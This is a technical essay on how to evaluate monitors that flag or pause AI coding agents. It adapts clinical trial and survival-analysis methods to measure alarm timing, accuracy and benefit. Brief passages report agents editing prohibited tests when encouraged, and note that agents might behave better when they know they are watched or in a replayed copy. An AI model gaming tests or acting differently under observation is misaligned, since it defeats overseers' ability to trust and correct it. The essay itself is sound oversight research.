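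A target trial is the randomized trial a researcher would run to answer a causal question if they could. Measuring a monitor's accuracy doesn't require such a trial, but researchers can still use its rule that observation starts at a moment someone could have recognized at the time.

### Why accurate alarms may prevent little

Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, work out when the two questions have the same answer. If a model makes one prediction per patient, its true positives are the most outcomes that its alarms could prevent. If the intervention multiplies every flagged patient's risk by the same factor ρ, then

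outcomes prevented = (1 − ρ) × true positives

With ρ at 0.5, a model that catches 100 outcomes prevents 50 and one that catches 80 prevents 40, so the model with the higher recall is also more useful. If ρ varies, the model with the higher recall may not be more useful. Suppose two monitors each catch 80 of 100 database deletions, the first about ten steps ahead and the second one step ahead. If an alarm only notifies a reviewer, who needs three steps' time to respond, the second monitor prevents none of the deletions.

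Schuler and colleagues show the effect in a simulation. Their "patients" are points that a steady force and a random wind push along a line, and the outcome is crossing a boundary. The intervention pushes a point back, but fails if the point already has too much momentum. A model estimates the risk of crossing within five time steps and raises at most one alarm per patient. They first count alarms on records without interventions, then simulate a trial with 1,000 patients in each group.

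| Alarm threshold | Alarms on records | True positives | Precision | Alarms in trial | Outcomes prevented in trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 908 | 702 | 77% | 907 | 606 |
| 0.4 | 435 | 348 | 80% | 495 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 136 | 98 | 72% | 152 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 13 | 62% | 24 | 27 |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 slightly improved precision, but the number of outcomes prevented per alarm fell from 0.67 to 0.15, probably because a higher threshold delays the alarm until the push comes too late. The 27 prevented outcomes in the last row exceed the 13 true positives, probably by chance, since two groups of 1,000 can easily differ by 20 outcomes without any effect. The paper also gives the test set's size as 500 patients, which can't be right if 908 of them had an alarm, so the comparison between records and trial is approximate.

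An outcome-anchored test gives full credit for alarms raised just before the incident, which are the ones most likely to come too late. How much this matters depends on what the alarm does. A monitor that automatically blocks a proposed deletion can act at the last step, so its accuracy and benefit are closely related.

Interrupting an agent can also do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when an agent would fail its task, with an overall AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning. On a set of factual questions, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% and left another's at 70%.

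Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a 50-task pilot with simulated household chores, p was about 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. Because p was above the resulting threshold of 82%, Vasudev and colleagues predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

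On the factual questions, one agent answered 57% correctly without interruptions, 51% with the trained model's interruptions and 49% with equally frequent random ones. Even perfect prediction of failures would have raised accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the agent.

The values of r and d partly reflect luck, because they come from comparing separate attempts at the same task. Choosing the better of two attempts would have raised the 57% to 68%, which suggests that about a quarter of failed tasks succeed on a second try without any help. Luck cancels out in the net change, but it makes r and d unreliable for predicting results on tasks with a different failure rate.

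### Writing the trial down

In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, Hernán and Robins (2016) suggest that researchers who can't run a trial should still write its protocol, then copy each part as closely as existing records allow. They call this emulating the target trial. They use the example of whether hormone therapy after menopause raises the risk of breast cancer within five years.

The 2025 TARGET statement is a 21-item checklist for reporting such studies. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues ask researchers to describe the trial and its emulation side by side, as in the table below.

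Suppose a company's monitor scores every run of a coding agent, but its alarms pause the agent only in projects where pausing is turned on. The company wants to know whether to turn on pausing in every project.

| Part of the protocol | Target trial | Emulation from the company's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | New runs in which the agent can write to a production database | The same, judged from the permissions at the start of the run |
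| Strategies | Pause at the first alarm until a person approves or ends the run, or record alarms and never pause | The same |
| Assignment | A coin flip for each run | The project's setting when the run starts |
| Time zero | The coin flip, just before the first step | The start of the run |
| Follow-up | From time zero to the first incident, the end of the run or 24 hours, whichever comes first | The same |
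| Outcome | An incident that takes effect and, separately, whether the agent completes the task | The same, labeled by people who cannot see alarms or pauses |
| Causal contrast | Difference between the strategies in the share of runs with an incident | The same |
| Analysis | Compare all runs by assigned strategy, allowing for similarity between runs from the same project | The same, with adjustment for task type, agent version and the project's earlier incidents |

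The comparison in the table is an intention-to-treat effect, meaning each run counts under the strategy it started with, whatever happens later. If a reviewer in a pausing project ignores an alarm, the run still counts under pausing.

A run must meet the eligibility criteria at time zero, judged only on information available then. Its strategy is fixed at the same moment, and incidents count from then on. This rule excludes immortal time, because a run can't enter the pausing group by going long enough without an incident to be paused. If an agent in a pausing project deletes the database at step 3, before any alarm, the incident still counts against pausing.

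The rule also excludes outcome-anchored windows, since nobody could enroll a run ten steps before its deletion without knowing in advance when the deletion would happen. Schuler and colleagues object for this reason to a study that made its predictions a set number of days before each kidney injury.

Getting time zero right does not make the two groups comparable. Projects may have switched pausing on because they had already had an incident, or because their engineers were unusually careful. The evaluator can adjust only for differences that the logs record. Vart (2026) argues in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* that "emulation" is misleading because existing records can't reproduce random assignment or blinding.

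That warning is fair, but design errors are common enough to be worth removing on their own. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that 70% of 200 observational drug studies published in 2022 had at least one bias caused by the researchers' own design choices. A company can also randomize new runs, which researchers working from old hospital records cannot do.

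### A new trial at every tool call

The trial above would help a company decide whether to switch pausing on, but it wouldn't show when in a run a pause does the most good. For that question, a run is eligible at every tool call until it is paused, has an incident or ends. Hernán and Robins say researchers can start the trial at one eligible moment, such as the first or a random one, or start a new trial at each.

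Keogh, Gran and colleagues (2021), in *Causal inference in survival analysis using longitudinal observational data*, describe how such a sequence works, using yearly clinic visits by people with cystic fibrosis. For a coding agent, the steps would be:

1. At tool call t, take every run that is still going, has had no incident and has never been paused. The agent has proposed the call but not yet carried it out.
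2. Compare the runs that receive a pause at this call with those that don't, adjusting for the monitor's score and the history so far.
3. Count incidents from call t onward, including any caused by the proposed call.
4. Repeat at call t + 1, then combine the results.

The table shows three runs in three of these trials. Run X deletes a database at call 31 without being paused, run Y finishes at call 12, and run Z is paused at call 20 and finishes safely.

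| Time zero | Run X | Run Y | Run Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 10 | Not paused | Not paused | Not paused |
| Call 20 | Not paused | Already over | Paused |
| Call 31 | Not paused, incident follows at once | Already over | Not eligible, because of the earlier pause |

The eligible runs at each call correspond to the risk set in case-control sampling, minus any runs with an earlier pause. Run X enters 31 trials, and its one deletion counts in all of them, so the analyst has to treat these entries as a single run when calculating the confidence interval.

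Run Z enters the trial at call 10 as an unpaused run but is paused at call 20. If the trial compares pausing now with never pausing, the evaluator has to stop following Z at call 20 and give more weight to similar runs that continued without a pause.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, ran the randomized version. In one experiment, an AI agent handled orders for a simulated shop. At every tool call, a coin flip decided whether the call went ahead or a stronger model reviewed it first. The repeated coin flips let them estimate three effects:

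- the effect of reviewing one call when later reviews remain random
- the effect of reviewing one call when no later call gets a review
- the gain from a complete policy, such as reviewing every order cancellation, over never reviewing

The first estimate needs little more than the known probability of a review. The other two also rely on a statistical model of how the effect varies, because few runs follow any particular policy by chance. With ten tool calls, for example, only one run in 1,024 would have no reviews. To check the model, Sawarni and colleagues tested nine policies directly, with 456 new runs each. Eight of the nine results fell within the intervals they calculated from the randomized runs.

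The measured benefit of a review varied with the type of call. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing calls that build a timestamp raised the agent's score by 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 12.6. For all calls involving time and calculations, the gain was 1.8 points and the interval included zero. But the analysis covered 49 groups of calls, so two or three intervals would exclude zero by chance even if reviews had no effect.

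Another of their experiments measured something closer to misbehavior. After each failed attempt at a coding problem, a coin flip decided whether the agent received a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. The message raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and 9.4 points after the fifth, when one attempt remained. The uncertainty intervals for these estimates overlap, so the difference only suggests that the effect grows over time. The agents in all these experiments were also relatively small models.

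### When the reviewer takes a while

If an alarm calls a human reviewer rather than stopping the agent at once, the strategy needs a grace period, as in "a person reviews the run within five steps". During those five steps, an unreviewed run is consistent with both that strategy and "nobody reviews the run within five steps".

Suppose 100 runs raise an alarm at step 20. Ten have an incident at step 21 or 22, before any reviewer arrives. At step 23, reviewers open 30 of the remaining 90 runs at random. Their review has no effect, and 20% of both the reviewed and the unreviewed runs have an incident after step 25.

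A simple comparison makes the review look useful. Six of the 30 reviewed runs have an incident, or 20%, compared with 22 of the 70 unreviewed runs, or 31%. The difference arises because all ten early incidents count as unreviewed. Cloning, censoring and weighting removes it:

1. **Clone.** Make two copies of each run at step 20 and assign one to each strategy. The ten early incidents now count under both.
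2. **Censor.** Stop following a copy when its run departs from the assigned strategy. For the 30 reviewed runs, the "nobody reviews" copies stop at step 23. For the 60 that never get a review, the "review" copies stop at step 25.
3. **Weight.** Let the remaining copies stand in for the ones that stopped. The 30 reviewed runs represent 90, so each has a weight of 3. The 60 unreviewed runs also represent 90, so each has a weight of 1.5.

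The share of runs with an incident is then

with review: (10 + 6 × 3) / 100 = 28%

without review: (10 + 12 × 1.5) / 100 = 28%

*De‐Mystifying the Clone‐Censor‐Weight Method for Causal Research Using Observational Data* (Gaber, Ghazarian and colleagues, 2024) explains the method using lung cancer surgery with a grace period of 182 days. A patient who dies on day 112 without surgery counts under both the surgery and no-surgery strategies, since nobody knows whether surgery would have followed. Starting follow-up on day 182 would also avoid immortal time, but it would exclude that patient, and the results would apply only to people who survived until then.

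Agent logs need shorter time intervals than cancer registries, and target trial emulation can use them. *Timing of nebulized colistimethate sodium following bronchodilator airway conditioning in hospital-acquired pneumonia* compares starting an inhaled drug within 90 minutes with starting it later, and estimates the probability of censoring in five-minute intervals.

Real reviewers don't choose runs at random. If they open half of the runs with high scores and a tenth of those with low scores, the reviewed runs need weights of 2 and 10. The weights also have to reflect anything else that affects both the reviewer's choice and the risk of an incident. If an engineer phones the reviewer about a strange run and nobody logs the call, the weights will be wrong.

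Cloning also rules out an intention-to-treat comparison, because every run starts in both groups. The result is an estimate of the effect of following each strategy, which epidemiologists call a per-protocol effect.

### Alarms that erase their own evidence

A monitor that pauses agents changes the data used to measure its accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs would have an incident if left alone. The monitor raises an alarm in 80 of these runs before the incident would occur, and also in 200 benign runs. Pausing the agents prevents 60 of the 80 incidents.

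| What happens after an alarm | Incidents in the log | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run continues | 100 | 29% | 80% |
| Every run pauses | 40 | 7% | 50% |
| A random half of the runs pause, and the evaluator counts each unpaused alarm twice | 70 | 29% | 80% |

In the second row, 60 correct alarms are counted as false because the pauses prevented the incidents. If pauses always worked, measured precision and recall would both be zero. This is less of a problem for alarms on a proposed action, because the log still contains the command and a person can judge whether it would have done harm. If the pause comes ten steps earlier, the log has no such command to judge.

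**Silent operation** avoids the problem by recording alarms without acting on them. Schuler and colleagues recommend counting only the first alarm in each run, since a real pause would have changed everything after it. This gives the number of runs that would have an alarm and an upper limit on the incidents that pausing could prevent, here 80. Estimating the true figure, 60, requires an assumption about how well pauses work. The counts also assume that agents and users would behave the same way before the first alarm if the monitor were live, which may be false for an agent that knows it could be stopped. The main drawback is that incidents go ahead, so silent operation is easiest to justify in a test environment or where backups can undo the damage.

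**Randomized pausing** measures both the monitor's accuracy and the benefit of pausing. In the example, 10 of the 140 runs paused after an alarm still have an incident, compared with 40 of the 140 that continue after one. Pausing therefore prevented 30 incidents, and pausing on every alarm would have prevented about 60. A developer can limit the damage by letting fewer runs continue, but the estimate becomes less precise. If only a tenth continued, the accuracy figures would be based on 28 runs with about eight incidents.

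Sawarni and colleagues set out the assumptions. The coin flip makes the groups comparable, but every run must have some chance of getting each option. If the most alarming runs are always paused, the experiment can't show what pausing them achieves. Pausing one run must also not affect the others. This assumption could fail if paused runs fill up the reviewers' queue, or if two agents work on the same database and stopping one protects the other's data.

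**Replay** restores a copy of the run at the moment of the alarm and continues it in a test environment, both with and without the pause. Each version must be run several times because agents can act differently on each attempt. The evaluator can then compare both outcomes from the same starting point without putting a real database at risk. Replay can also show how runs that a live monitor paused could have ended.

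The results depend on how accurately the evaluator can restore the environment. Vasudev and colleagues could undo an action and restore the earlier state in their benchmarks, but a real coding run may depend on a colleague's replies, an outside service or files that have since changed. An agent might also notice that it is in a copy and behave better than it would have in the original. Replays without the pause would then contain fewer incidents, and the evaluator would underestimate how many the pause prevents.

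## What should a valid evaluation do and report?

A valid evaluation gives the monitor the same information it would have in live use, at the same times. It also counts errors in units that matter to whoever answers the alarms. Evaluators should settle details such as the window and threshold before they see any scores, because otherwise they can easily end up with choices that happen to suit the monitor.

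### What the alarm is for

An evaluation plan should start with what happens after an alarm, because an entry in the next day's audit, a blocked command and a call to a human reviewer need different evidence. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a systematic review, warns against comparing AUROCs across prediction horizons for this reason. A model that predicts delirium over the next 12 hours can use signs that appear just before it starts, so it may score higher than one that predicts at admission. The admission model may still be more useful, because it leaves time to act.

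Next comes the schedule, meaning the moments at which the monitor produces a score, such as every tool call or every tenth step. The evaluator also has to define what the score should predict. For early warning, the formula in *Multi-Omics and Digital Biomarkers for Dynamic Cardiometabolic Risk Prediction* carries over directly:

risk at step t = P(t < T ≤ t + h | T > t, H(t))

T is the step of the incident, h is the horizon in steps, and H(t) is all the information available by step t. With a horizon of ten, the score at step 20 estimates the probability of an incident in steps 21 to 30, given that none has occurred by step 20. A monitor that blocks commands has a simpler target, which is whether the action the agent proposes at step t is itself the incident.

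The choice of horizon affects the results. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained separate predictors of agent failure for horizons from three steps to no limit. They aimed for false alarms on 10% of successful runs. Lead is the share of a failed run that remained at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Recall | Average lead |
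|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | No limit | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| WebArena (websites) | 3 steps | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | No limit | 65.7% | 40.1% |

Longer horizons gave more lead on all four of the study's benchmarks, but recall sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Longer horizons also make more steps count as positive. The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a random ranking roughly equals the share of positives. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, this score rose from 0.56 at the shortest horizon to 0.96 at the longest, while the share of positive steps rose from 7% to 76%. Evaluators who use this measure should publish the share of positives with it.

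### Marking the onset

At least two people should mark the first step of each incident without seeing the monitor's scores. The evaluator should publish how often they chose the same step and, when they didn't, how far apart their choices were. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025), a guide for hospital models that keep updating their predictions, suggests having a group of experts agree on each outcome, which reduces errors but takes more work.

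Even careful labels may be too rough to measure a delay of one or two steps. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate every turn of failed dialogs and agent runs from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. Depending on the dataset, only 5% to 11% of turns had an average rating of at least 4, and the first of these came 59% to 84% of the way through. On 50 runs, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.49 to 0.74. That is enough agreement to support the general pattern, but probably not to identify the exact step where a failure began. The models also rated each run with hindsight, because they had read it to the end.

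Recall and false-positive rates for complete runs don't require an exact onset, because they depend only on which runs contain an incident. For delays, the evaluator can repeat the calculation with each annotator's onset label. If one annotator marks step 27 and another marks step 31, an alarm at step 29 is either two steps late or two steps early, and the evaluator should publish both figures.

Another solution is to plant incidents at known steps. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) did this with faults such as loops and corrupted tool results. However, without recalibration, the monitors did no better than chance on a small set of naturally occurring failures, with AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.42. Planted incidents are therefore better for measuring detection delay than for estimating how many real incidents a monitor would find.

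### Keeping out the future

The hospital guide recommends a simple test for information from the future. Researchers process a complete record, then process it again piece by piece up to each prediction time, and check that the results match. For a transcript, the evaluator can build the monitor's input for step 20 from the complete 40-step file and again from a file that stops at step 20. Any difference means that later information got into the input. Comparing inputs is better than comparing scores, because a language model may give the same text two different scores.

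Some events need two timestamps. A blood test describes the patient at the time of the draw, but the result may arrive more than a day later. The guide dates the outcome by the time of the draw and allows a model to use the result only once it arrives. Suppose an agent starts a background job at step 27 that will delete a database, and the log entry about the deletion arrives at step 33. The incident is dated to step 27, but the monitor may use the log entry only from step 33.

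The monitor's other inputs need the same check. Baidya and colleagues give their predictors "normalized time" as well as the transcript. The normalization is harmless if it divides the step number by a fixed limit, but not if it divides by the run's final length.

Like a target trial, the guide applies the same rule to choosing who enters a study. Testing a detector only on runs that a security team later reviewed would break this rule.

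### Whole benign runs and a separate threshold

The monitor should score benign runs from start to finish on the schedule it will follow in use. This can be expensive. Baidya and colleagues measured a cost of $0.01 to $0.03 per decision for a monitor that prompts GPT-5.2. At that price, scoring 5,000 benign runs at each of 40 steps would cost $2,000 to $6,000, and more if the transcripts were long. Scoring the same runs with their own small monitor would cost $5 or less.

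If the budget is tight, scoring fewer complete runs is better than scoring excerpts from all of them. Scoring 500 runs would cost $200 to $600. If the monitor flagged five of them, the estimated run-level false-positive rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. Scoring only every fifth step also saves money, but the result applies only to a monitor that also scores every fifth step when deployed.

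The evaluator should set the alarm threshold on runs that play no part in the final test. Huang and colleagues set it from the highest scores of n successful runs, as *E-valuator* does, and sort these maxima from lowest to highest. For a permitted run-level false-alarm rate α, they place the threshold just above the maximum in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and a permitted rate of 10%, k is 90, so nine runs would set off an alarm. The method needs at least 9 runs for a rate of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. It limits the false-alarm rate only on average over many possible sets of runs, which is a weaker guarantee than *E-valuator* offers.

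The false-alarm rate on the test runs can therefore exceed the target. On τ²-Bench, the target was 10% and the measured rate was between 10.8% and 13.1%, depending on the horizon. With 718 successful runs for setting the threshold and another 718 for testing, chance could account for a difference of about three percentage points.

A change of agent can cause much larger errors. When Dubey set a monitor's threshold on runs by one language model and applied it to runs by another, the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.527. After recalibration on the second model's runs, its AUROC was 0.885. A monitor can also rank runs well without having a useful threshold. On 1,882 runs from another research project, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but detected only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, which is no better than flagging 5% of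 runs at random. Dubey attributes this to the monitor having little time to react, since 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the onset.

### Counting runs or tasks instead of steps

Steps from the same run resemble each other, so 10,000 steps from 200 runs contain much less information than 10,000 independent steps. Suppose each run has 50 steps and the correlation between false alarms at any two steps of a run is 0.2. The variance of the measured false alarm rate is then 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 times what it would be for independent steps, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 930 independent steps.

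To get a realistic confidence interval, the evaluator can draw 200 runs at random with replacement, keep all the steps of each, and recalculate the result. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

If many runs attempt the same task, the evaluator should sample whole tasks rather than individual runs. The TerminalBench data contain 34,397 runs but only 89 tasks, and all 89 appear in both the training and the test data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure performance on unseen tasks. Measuring it would require keeping some tasks out of training, and the width of the confidence interval would then depend mostly on how many were kept out.

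### Measures that take account of time

Recall can look perfect when the alarms come too late to be useful. One simple baseline in the study by Huang and colleagues counted the agent's activities and compared them with those in successful runs. On three of the four benchmarks it flagged every failed run, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left when it did.

Medical statisticians have developed time-dependent versions of the AUROC. Heagerty and Zheng's *Survival Model Predictive Accuracy and ROC Curves* (2005) calculates accuracy at each moment, using only the people still at risk. *Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data* (2025) gives formulas for two versions. In both, X(t) is the score at step t, i is a positive run and j is a comparison run. Tied scores count as half.

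The cumulative version reads all scores at a fixed step s, called a landmark, and counts a run as positive if its incident comes within the next h steps:

AUROC(s, h) = P(Xᵢ(s) > Xⱼ(s) | s < Tᵢ ≤ s + h, Tⱼ > s + h)

The incident version compares runs that have an incident at step t with runs that are still going at that step and have had none:

AUROC(t) = P(Xᵢ(t) > Xⱼ(t) | Tᵢ = t, Tⱼ > t)

The following five runs show how these measures differ. The monitor raises an alarm at a score of 7 or more, and run 4 has only one alarm. A benign run never has an incident, so it meets the condition on Tⱼ.

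| Run | Incident | Last step | Score at step 20 | Score at step 30 | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 25 | 40 | 6 | 8 | Step 27 |
| 2 | Step 30 | 40 | 3 | 9 | Step 30 |
| 3 | Step 45 | 50 | 5 | 4 | Step 41 |
| 4 | None | 76 | 2 | 5 | Step 52 |
| 5 | None | 24 | 4 | Already over | None |

At step 20 with a horizon of ten, runs 1 and 2 are positive and the other three are comparison runs. Run 1 scores higher than all three, but run 2 scores higher than only run 4, so the monitor ranks four of the six pairs correctly. At step 30, run 2 is positive and only runs 3 and 4 can serve as comparisons.

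| Measure | Calculation | Result | Task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative AUROC at step 20, horizon of ten | 4 of 6 pairs | 0.67 | Warning before the incident |
| Incident AUROC at step 30 | 2 of 2 pairs | 1.00 | Catching the incident as it happens |
| Recall with a ten-step lookahead | 1 of 3 incidents had an alarm in the ten steps before it | 33% | Warning before the incident |
| Delay from onset to first alarm | 2 steps in run 1, 0 in run 2 | Median of 1 step | Catching the incident as it happens |
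| Alarms per thousand benign steps | 1,000 × 1/100 | 10 | Any live monitoring |
| Precision at a base rate of 1% | 0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5) | 2% | Judging finished runs |

The last row uses the general formula

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the base rate, R is recall and F is the run-level false-positive rate. An auditor of finished runs mainly needs these three numbers and can ignore the delay. For live monitoring, precision should count only alarms that come in time.

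Like risk-set sampling, the incident AUROC provides little evidence about early warning. The incident and cumulative versions can still be close when the horizon is short. Bansal and Heagerty (2019), in *A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods*, found close agreement at a one-year horizon in a study of bone marrow cancer. They recommend the incident version for following changes over time and consider landmarks useful when doctors need predictions at particular times. *Time-dependent AUC with right-censored data* (2012), a survey of such measures, considers the cumulative version better suited to medical decisions.

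Each landmark result should include the number of runs that had already ended and how many of those had an incident. *Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis using Joint Modeling* (2013) combines several landmarks by averaging their AUROCs, giving more weight to times with more comparable pairs. The separate results are still worth publishing because an average can hide the fact that a monitor works only late in a run.

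An evaluation that reports detection delays should also report how many incidents the monitor missed. Otherwise, a monitor that detects only obvious incidents could appear faster than one that also finds difficult ones after a few steps. A clearer report would give the share of all incidents caught at the onset, within one step, within two steps and so on. The Early Intervention Rate and interval credit reduce this information to a single cutoff.

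Alarm rates depend on whether every alarm counts or only the first in each run. Schuler and colleagues examined a hospital model that estimates a patient's risk of deterioration every hour. At a threshold of 4% risk, it raised 406,987 alarms, of which 61,753 were a patient's first. The patient deteriorated within 12 hours after 7% of all alarms, and at some point during the rest of the stay after 14% of first alarms.

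### Checking an existing benchmark

Five checks can show whether anchoring or related clues affect a benchmark's scores. Most require only the transcripts, the labels and a monitor the evaluator can rerun.

The evaluator replaces the monitor with a program that receives only the number of steps in each excerpt or the excerpt's position in the run. An AUROC near 0.5 means that these features don't reveal the label by themselves. If the program scores nearly as well as the real monitor, the benchmark provides little evidence that the monitor's scores reflect what the agent is doing. At a fixed landmark, a step counter must score exactly 0.5, and any other result points to a mistake in how the excerpts were cut.

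**Random alarms.** The evaluator should compare the monitor with an alarm that fires at random, as often per benign step as the monitor does. If the random alarm flags a larger share of positive runs than benign runs, the positive runs give it more chances to fire. The same comparison works for early warning. At ten alarms per thousand steps, a random alarm would fire in the ten steps before about 10% of incidents, so a monitor with the same alarm rate and a ten-step recall of 10% would do no better than chance.

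The evaluator first masks everything after the incident and scores the runs again, then masks the incident step too and rescores. Both times, benign runs need to be cut at matching steps. A large drop after the first mask means the monitor relied on the aftermath and probably couldn't have blocked the action. If the score drops to 0.5 after the second, the monitor recognizes the incident but gives no advance warning. If the score stays high, the monitor may have found early signs, or it may be responding to the type of task. Comparing runs within the same task can test whether task type explains the score.

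A valid evaluation should plot AUROC against lag, using scores from k steps before each incident and comparing every positive run with the risk set at the same step. A gradual fall as k increases suggests that signs of trouble build up before the incident, and the curve shows how much warning is realistic. A sudden fall between lag 0 and lag 1 means that the monitor detects only the incident itself. A flat, high curve suggests that the monitor is detecting a constant feature of the runs, such as a hidden instruction or a difference between tasks. Every lag should include the same incidents. Otherwise, the curve may change only because the set of runs changes.

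The curve can also reveal data leakage. Suppose an agent behaves normally until it reads a malicious email at step 15. Nothing before step 15 can be a sign of the sabotage that follows, so an AUROC well above 0.5 at step 10 must come from some other difference between the positive and benign runs.

The most direct check is to score the same monitor on the same runs with both anchored and run-time windows. If the anchored score is higher, the difference measures the inflation for that monitor on those runs. If the scores are similar, anchoring had little effect there. If the anchored score is lower, the anchored window may have left out useful evidence, or the benign runs may have had more chances of a high score. To get a confidence interval for the difference, the evaluator should calculate both scores on each random draw of runs.

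The two tests should differ only in their windows, which is hard to achieve. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the second version of Epic's sepsis model in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. One test compared the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis with the highest score in the whole stay for patients without sepsis. The other took each patient's recent scores every hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

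| Test | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One score per stay, chosen with knowledge of the outcome | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Scores every hour | 0.62 | 4% |
| Scores every hour, with alarms silenced for eight hours after each one | 0.53 | Not given |

Tuttle and colleagues attribute the drop of 0.24 partly to choosing scores with knowledge of the outcome. But the first test also took the highest score from a longer period, and half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a high score. The hourly test compared patients only at the same hour of their stay, so differences between early and late hours could not improve the model's result. The drop therefore combines several effects. An evaluator could separate them by first moving the windows while keeping one score per run, then adding the remaining scores.

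The last row concerns the alarm policy rather than the windows. When a policy silences repeated alarms, a false alarm early in a stay can silence one that would have mattered a few hours later. If a developer plans to silence repeated alarms from an AI monitor, the evaluation should silence them in the same way.
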